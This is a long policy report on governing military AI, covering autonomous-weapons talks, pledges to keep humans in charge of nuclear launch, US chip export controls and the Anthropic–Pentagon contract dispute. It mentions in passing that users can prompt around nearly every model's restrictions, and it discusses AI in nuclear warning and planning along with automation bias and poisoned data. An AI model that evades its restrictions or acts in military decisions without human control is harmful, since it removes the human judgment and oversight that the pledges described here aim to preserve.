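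The United States announced its political declaration on military AI in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported that summit's call to action. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of principles, and both the United States and China declined. Since neither would sign a nonbinding text, they are unlikely to ratify a strict protocol soon.

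American forces have their own rules, which the Pentagon can change without consulting any other state. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it, although some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions.

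### If the military powers stay out

A CCW protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Critics argue that a strict one would restrain countries that were never likely to misuse autonomous weapons and leave the dangerous countries free. 日本時事新聞 applies this argument to Japan, which would accept limits that did not cover its neighbours' weapons. The concern matters more to a government that fears war with one of those neighbours, since one-sided restraint could weaken deterrence.

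Supporters answer that a treaty also affects states that never sign it. When most governments treat a weapon as unlawful, its makers lose customers, allies may refuse to join operations that use it, and any state that uses it faces diplomatic consequences. Bans on other weapons offer some evidence for this. But stigma probably works best against weapons that armies can do without. Autonomous navigation has made Ukrainian drone strikes several times more likely to succeed, and no army at war would give that up to protect its reputation. The September definition would let armies keep it as long as a pilot still picked the target. Weapons that find and attack people on their own are easier to stigmatise, and armies do not yet depend on them.

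Supporters can make a better argument from national practice. A weapon that behaves unpredictably can hit its own side, so officers already have reason to want testing, limits on where and how long it operates, and an off switch. The Pentagon's directive contains versions of all three, and the United States and Russia both joined the consensus on the September elements, which include similar measures. An international text could make these practices harder to abandon under pressure and give other states a standard to cite when a state abandons them.

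A ban on targeting people would change much more, but it is also the rule the military powers are least likely to accept. Its supporters have until 2028 to choose between a modest CCW text, probably not legally binding, that the United States might join, and a stronger treaty negotiated elsewhere without the United States, Russia and perhaps China.

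## Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and major strikes

The narrowest rule on military uses of AI requires a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some versions extend this to other major strikes, such as a missile attack on an enemy's air defences, but most weapons are unaffected. In early December 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for such human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend their conference.

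Advocates want to start here because a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and bring retaliation within the hour, whereas a drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank may kill the driver. The rule also concerns few states, since only nine have nuclear weapons, and the United States, Russia and China own about nine in ten warheads. Civilian developers would not have to change anything.

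A state also benefits from keeping humans in charge of its own weapons, whereas it does not benefit from keeping its own compute under a ceiling. If a government secretly breaks such a ceiling, it may get a better model than its rival, so each side has to worry about cheating. A government that secretly lets software decide whether to launch gains much less, and it risks a fault starting a war that destroys its own cities. It therefore has good reason to keep the promise even if its rival does not, and less need to inspect the rival's bunkers.

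This reasoning is weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war. The Soviet Union had that fear, and in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter so it could still retaliate. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew.

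### From warning to launch

Nuclear command involves several functions, and AI could take a part in each.

| Function | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Analysts check satellite and radar data for missile launches | Flag launches and predict where the missiles will land |
| Advice | Advisers tell the leader what the enemy may intend | Summarise reports and forecast the enemy's next move |
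| Planning | Staff officers match weapons to targets | Draft strike options and rank them |
| Authorisation | The leader orders an attack or refuses | Give the order |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Pass on the order and fire without a crew |

Public promises mainly concern authorisation and launch. None keeps AI out of warning, advice or planning, and at least one nuclear power wants AI to help its commanders. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, says that AI would give commanders better awareness of a situation and "improve international stability".

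### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made their commitment in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They restated it in October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which the French delegate read on behalf of all three. They promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The restatement matters because the Trump administration joined it, and the original was made under Joe Biden.

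"Executing" covers the launch, and "informing" covers earlier steps. A warning of incoming missiles surely informs the decision to retaliate, so human analysts should presumably stay involved in checking it. But the pledge does not define which actions are critical or how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who watches a screen while software sorts the radar tracks might satisfy the pledge.

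China made a narrower promise when Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the two governments as affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers authorisation but does not mention the information behind the decision, so either side could let software run its warning and planning systems and still keep the promise. It also does not apply to conventional strikes, even those on an enemy's nuclear forces.

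### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico wanted the United Nations to go further and proposed the resolution that the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over all of nuclear command, including systems that use AI. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They may choose to report on how they carry this out, as far as their national security allows. General Assembly resolutions of this type are not binding.

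The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

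The three Western powers said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, while repeating their own pledge. The United States also objected more broadly to UN work on AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, having supported a similar one in 2024, because it feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. France and Britain neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection was evidently to the nuclear text.

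Other governments explained their votes in November 2025, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition without winning over the nuclear powers. Switzerland, another supporter, made the most useful criticism. It said the text did not address what human control of nuclear weapons specifically involves, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

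### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The account of the military part of the understanding comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's preferred name for AI, short for "super intelligence". He then said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military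 actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would have quite different effects. If humans must take part in every military decision, an army could not use a drone that picks its own targets, and the Pentagon would have to tighten its directive on autonomous weapons. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an offensive and then send thousands of such drones into it. "Major" is also open to argument. It presumably includes a missile attack on an air base, but whether it includes a cyberattack on a power grid or the sinking of one patrol boat is less clear.

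"Involved" is weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used. But the Shenzhen understanding seems to extend beyond nuclear weapons, which could matter a good deal in a war between the United States and China. Either side might begin with conventional missiles or cyberattacks against the other's satellites and headquarters, some of which may also serve its nuclear forces. A rule that kept software from starting such an attack would remove one route to nuclear war that the Lima promise does not cover.

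Reuters cited no written text of the understanding and no Chinese confirmation of it, and neither had surfaced by early December. The headline of TechRadar's 28 November article, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), added that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The silence is noticeable because when the two governments agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, they published nearly the same wording within a day of each other (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xi did say that month that AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026), but this was a general remark about the technology, not a pledge about China's armed forces.

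So far, the only evidence of the Shenzhen promise is one American official's account of a conversation. That official, Bessent, said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the promise, and in the same interview he defended tighter limits on chips for China. A government can apparently accept this kind of rule while refusing to slow its own AI development.

### Where Russia stands

Russia has made no known comparable promise, and it did not take part in the talks in Lima or Shenzhen. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly asked Russia and China to match the Western pledge, and China partly did so six months later. Russia voted against both of the 2025 resolutions, and no public explanation of its vote on the nuclear command resolution is known.

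This is a serious gap, because Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other state, and with Perimeter its planners once came closer to automatic retaliation than anyone else is known to have come. Russia's vote alone does not show that it intends to delegate launch, since the United States, Britain and France voted the same way, but those three explained their votes and repeated a commitment when they did. According to BigGo Finance, Trump spoke after Shenzhen of a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin and said he was "very, very confident" about it. That meeting would be an obvious occasion to ask Putin to accept the sentence that Xi accepted in 2024.

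### Whether the promises cost anything

A sceptic can object that these promises cannot make war less likely because they don't change any government's plans. On this view, no president wants to let a machine make the most important decision of the office.

This is probably right about present plans for launch, but plans can change. Faster missiles, or weapons aimed at a country's leaders, would give its government the same reason to automate that the Soviet Union had. A public promise makes that change harder, because officials who proposed automatic launch would have to explain why the country should break its word, and rivals who learned of the proposal would have grounds to protest before a crisis began. Because the promise requires so little, governments can also make it even when they agree on almost nothing else, and then use it as a starting point for talks on the earlier functions.

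The vote on Mexico's resolution suggests that wider promises do require states to give something up. Britain, France and the United States had already accepted human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, but they would not support a demand for human control over the whole command system, even in a non-binding text. They most likely want to remain free to use AI in warning and planning. So the objection holds for a ban on letting machines decide to launch, which requires the nuclear powers to give up almost nothing, but it fails for rules on the functions where armed forces are more likely to use AI.

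### A few minutes to decide

The other, more damaging objection is that a human can make the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, while everything that person knows about the attack comes from software. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning. Suppose a warning model shows forty missiles heading for a country's silos, a second model forecasts another salvo, and planning software ranks immediate retaliation above every other option. The president has eight minutes to decide and, with no other information about the attack, approves the top-ranked option.

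In its resolution, the General Assembly warned of "shortened action and response windows" and of automation bias, and it noted that AI systems can produce false or misleading output. Klare adds that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" the whole process and lead to a hasty launch. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that speakers at a forum in New York again raised the loss of time to respond ahead of the December 2026 conference.

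One reply is that a hurried human is still better than none. A leader who finds a warning implausible can wait, while an automatic system would carry on, though how readily people defer to machines under pressure is an empirical question. Defenders of AI in nuclear command can also argue that good software saves time. If it confirms within seconds that a radar echo is a flock of birds, nobody has to wake the president. Switzerland made a related point, saying that the resolution should have given more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. The benefit depends largely on whether governments use the time saved to give the leader longer to decide or to respond faster.

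A better reply is to extend the promise to warning and advice. The word "informing" already gives the Western powers a basis for doing so. They could require human analysts to confirm an attack from the original data of two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, before a warning reaches the leader. They could also keep a warning model's output from going directly into planning software, label every claim that comes from a model, and always list waiting as an option. These rules would let armed forces use AI while still giving humans evidence to check. They would be harder to agree on than a one-sentence promise about launch, because describing procedures in such detail might show an enemy where to interfere.

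States could also reduce the time pressure on leaders. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate after a first strike, so its leader does not have to act on a warning alone. If its government made waiting the normal plan, the leader could see whether any missiles landed before deciding what to do.

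## US chip export controls as arms control without a treaty

A government that does not expect a rival to sign a compute treaty, or would not trust its signature, can refuse to sell the rival what it needs to build advanced AI. The United States has done this to China since 7 October 2022, when Joe Biden's administration barred sales of the best AI chips and of many machines that make such chips.

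In public, Biden presented the rules partly as help for American industry. The Japan Times reported in May 2023 that the Pentagon and the National Security Council also had "a second agenda: arms control". Officials hoped that denying China the chips would slow its military's development of AI weapons and give governments time to work out rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons. But three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That aim fits badly with buying time for negotiations, because a state that wants the largest possible lead would need to keep its controls even after reaching an agreement.

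### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. An exporter needs its licence to send China any chip above a performance limit. Since October 2023 the main yardstick has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value processed

The 2023 rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones with high performance per unit of area. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit values but gets the same score, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by quoting speed in another format.

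China could get around limits on chip exports by making its own chips, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts exports of chip-making tools, as do the Dutch and Japanese governments. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American tools, so it needs a US licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese designer, even if the chip never enters the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same principle to more chip-making equipment.

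BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence, and it forbids certain end uses, including military ones. These rules depend on the seller knowing the customer. Nvidia can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the factory, but it has to rely on paperwork to know whether a cloud firm in Shanghai will rent that chip to an air force laboratory. That is why the main limits apply to all of China and not only to its military.

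### From the A800 to the H200

BIS has changed the limits repeatedly, and Nvidia has designed chips to fit them. The 2022 limits covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold, so the limits then covered both chips. Nvidia next designed the H20, which had about a seventh of an H100's processing power but fast memory that made it good at running models.

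| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Legal in 2022, barred in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal at launch, restricted in April 2025, licensed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Barred until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Barred |

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend its chip controls to the rest of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls and added one on the weights of certain advanced models. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).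 The formal repeal took another eighteen months.

Donald Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration relented, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December Trump offered China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 percent of the sales revenue.

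The H200 policy took legal form on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence. They now decide case by case for chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026 and have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check samples of each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the sale must not breach the ban on military use.

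As arms control, these conditions are weak. The laboratory confirms how fast the chips are, but no comparable body checks how they are used after they arrive. The volume cap protects America's relative position, but it rises with American purchases. BIS also still presumes that it will refuse H200s to Chinese-owned companies for data centres outside China, even though American officials might find it easier to inspect the chips there.

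Few of the AI chips that the US licensed for China arrived, mainly because Beijing blocked imports. House of Representatives records, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), show that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and mark them "Approved, not shipped". If all of them were H200s, they would have more computing power than Meta's Prometheus site. In July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was only loosening its block in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

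Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, then received about 10,000 H200s each. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

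### Rented chips and the defence bill

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A developer in Beijing could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally have shipped to China.

The government closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

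Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a developer with that many chips would need about a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The rule thus allows modest rentals but makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites, which would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for running finished models.

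Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) notes two exemptions: one for companies with American headquarters, if the exporters file monthly reports, and one for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The second is a real concession to China's consumer internet companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

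Congress wants to go further and leave the president less discretion. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that one chip bill had entered the Senate version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three:

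- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making tools from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

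The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses those sales. Its main effect would be to stop Trump from later approving them in exchange for a share of the revenue, as he did with the H20 and H200, unless the ban expired or Congress changed the law.

### What China has had to work with

The controls have probably reduced China's supply of computing power, but several leaks make it hard to say by how much. The best evidence is China's low domestic production. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 that year, whereas analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold China about a million H20s in 2024. Huawei's output also depends partly on foreign factories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million pieces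 of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders from front companies.

According to James, Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August 2026. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because domestic producers can win nearly all of a market by default when imports stop. China's total chip supply matters more, and the American Enterprise Institute's low estimate of the country's chip-making capacity suggests that supply remains small.

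Smuggling made up part of the difference. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but its middle figure is seven times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received legally in the summer of 2026.

Most of the known cases involve third countries. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading the American server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines with restricted Nvidia chips would go. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, of diverting chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). In June 2026, American officials feared that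 Chinese companies had bought banned Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). By late November, the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms (Nash, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

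Chinese developers themselves say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the best American ones and attributed this to less training compute. A developer has some motive to blame its equipment, but a company trying to attract users and investors has a stronger motive to hide such a gap.

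None of this shows that the controls have slowed the Chinese military. Its known purchases are small. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state arms companies awarded in 2020. It could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. A Reuters review of public tenders found that, after the ban, a military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 the following January. Secret contracts may be much larger. But an army that needs a handful of chips can get them from smugglers even when the controls hinder a frontier developer, which needs tens of thousands.

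### Dodge and Hochberg's case for denial

Some supporters of the controls see the lack of a treaty as an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an agreement would in practice bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements as precedents. They also argue that China trails in advanced models and chips, so a slowdown that it evaded would help it catch up.

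Dodge and Hochberg also think that AI is poorly suited to arms control. An inspector can count missiles, but the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack without any physical change that an inspector could see. They conclude that governments should control the industrial inputs to AI. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, cloud access, chip designs, software and skilled people, while American industry moves as fast as possible.

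Export controls do not depend on China's honesty, and the United States can impose them immediately, without negotiations or inspectors in Chinese data centres. For new chips, enforcement can happen mostly on the seller's side. But the men Singapore charged allegedly deceived two American companies, so controls can fail on that side too. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the authorities police these routes far too loosely.

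Dodge and Hochberg also write that computing time, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". If so, strict export controls could not work either, because they need someone to count chips abroad and find out who is using them. The November rule sets a ceiling of this kind. American officials can enforce it in Malaysia by applying pressure and threatening to cut off supplies. They have no right of entry in China, though a treaty might give them one. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that China would never allow honest inspections. That may be true, but the obstacle would then be China's government rather than the difficulty of counting chips.

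They cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could achieve the longer end of that range. This figure deserves some caution because, according to their note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section it appears in, based on a conversation with one author, and the authors then edited it.

Dodge and Hochberg mention a newer form of control in the journal version of their essay. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to treat its most recent models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. Dodge and Hochberg were unsure whether the letter covered use of the models, the models themselves or both, and they doubted that any developer could meet such a standard, because users can use prompts to get around nearly every model's restrictions. Their doubt applies to denial in general, because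 a rival that can use or copy the finished models gets much of the benefit of the chips it was denied.

### Self-reliance, civilian costs and containment

Critics object that the controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Before 2022, ByteDance had little reason to buy a Huawei chip when it could order a better one from Nvidia. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. China's government put another 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a state chip fund in 2024.

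China wanted its own chips long before the controls, however, and looser rules have not changed that. When Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing held most of the chips back, presumably to protect demand for domestic ones. It apparently accepted slower AI development now in return for independence later. If so, the United States can no longer keep China dependent just by selling it chips, and the controls on chip-making tools matter more than those on chips, because even heavy spending cannot quickly replace ASML's EUV machines.

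A second complaint is that the controls deprive hospitals, universities and online shops of chips in order to reach an army that buys them in tens or hundreds. Defenders answer that armies borrow from civilian developers. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's model. A chip shortage that slows DeepSeek should therefore slow the armed forces too, if they want the best general-purpose models. It would not affect a drone that uses a cheap module to recognise lorries. How much the harm to civilian users should count depends on which of these capabilities worries the American government, and the rules of October 2022 were meant to slow both.

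The complaint most relevant to war is that China sees the controls as containment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's objection to the chip measures in the defence bill. One need not take that objection at face value, but a Chinese planner who reads Sullivan or Dodge and Hochberg has grounds to think that the United States wants superiority, whatever the second agenda was. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and Dodge and Hochberg want "escalation dominance", the ability to come out ahead at every level of a conflict. China has responded with its own export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping limits on rare earths, then suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping.

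### Restraint on one side only

Lamberth and Scharre's definition of arms control requires an agreement between states, so the US chip export controls do not meet it. The controls resemble the Western embargoes of the Cold War, in which suppliers agreed among themselves what to withhold from the Soviet Union. The MATCH Act follows that model, since it would align Dutch and Japanese controls with US ones and require no commitment from China.

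The export controls limit China without limiting the United States. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States and Britain, but it knew how many they would build. China has no such assurance, because the United States may train models as large as it likes, however few chips China has. China therefore has no reason to stop smuggling, renting or building chips, and good reason to hurry. The controls may still reduce the danger of an arms race if they leave China too far behind to compete. They increase it if China stays close enough to think it can catch up, and DeepSeek's results with chips weakened to comply with the controls suggest that it has so far.

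The label "arms control" fits the chip controls in a narrower sense, as a way to restrain a rival's weapons for a while in order to negotiate about them. The officials whom the Japan Times described seem to have meant this. Their plan should be judged by how governments used the time. The main results between the United States and China since October 2022 are the Lima promise on nuclear weapons and the unpublished Shenzhen understanding. Nothing indicates that the chip controls brought China to either one, and neither sets rules for AI in sensors or cyberweapons. If Dodge and Hochberg's estimate is right, the controls will have lost half their effect some time between 2031 and 2036.

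## Proposals that combine limits on developers with limits on military use

Some analysts favor limiting both developers and armed forces, because either approach alone leaves a gap. Laws on developers mostly exempt military use, and weapons talks do not cover the training of general-purpose models. A model that helps a headquarters plan an air campaign can fall outside both kinds of rule, because its use is military but it does not count as a weapon.

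### Where civilian law stops

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and an army therefore still has to test it and report serious incidents. But once the army adapts its copy for a command post, the Act no longer covers that version. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, has broader exemptions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, and Article 3(2) lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as these comply with international law.

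The AI Act's preamble justifies exempting military AI partly on the ground that international law is a better framework for it. But the main international talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), do not cover how developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek train general-purpose models.

### Military data centres under a compute treaty

A compute treaty could close part of this gap if it also applied to defence ministries. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which appears to include clusters run by an air force. Generals would object that inspectors might learn their war plans, and negotiators would be tempted to exempt military sites.

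An unlimited military exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government could move a frontier developer's staff and chips onto a base and exceed the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within days, where inspectors couldn't see it. The exemption might even worsen the arms race, because frontier models could be trained legally only at military sites.

A small exemption would do less harm if the ceiling were high. If each state's armed forces could keep 1,000 H100-equivalents free from inspection, those chips, at 40 percent utilisation, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month but would need 79 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. So a state that wants a low ceiling has to insist on access to military sites, while one that would settle for a high ceiling can leave its rival some privacy. Either way, someone must check that the exempt cluster is no larger than declared.

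### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon

Developers can also restrict military use themselves, through their terms of sale. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic's terms allowed the armed forces to use its model, Claude, for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

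That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He later called Amodei's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

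On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security requires it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

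The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to the court, Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon was running it, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use abroad.

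### Two courts, two laws

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth acted under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under the older law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers.

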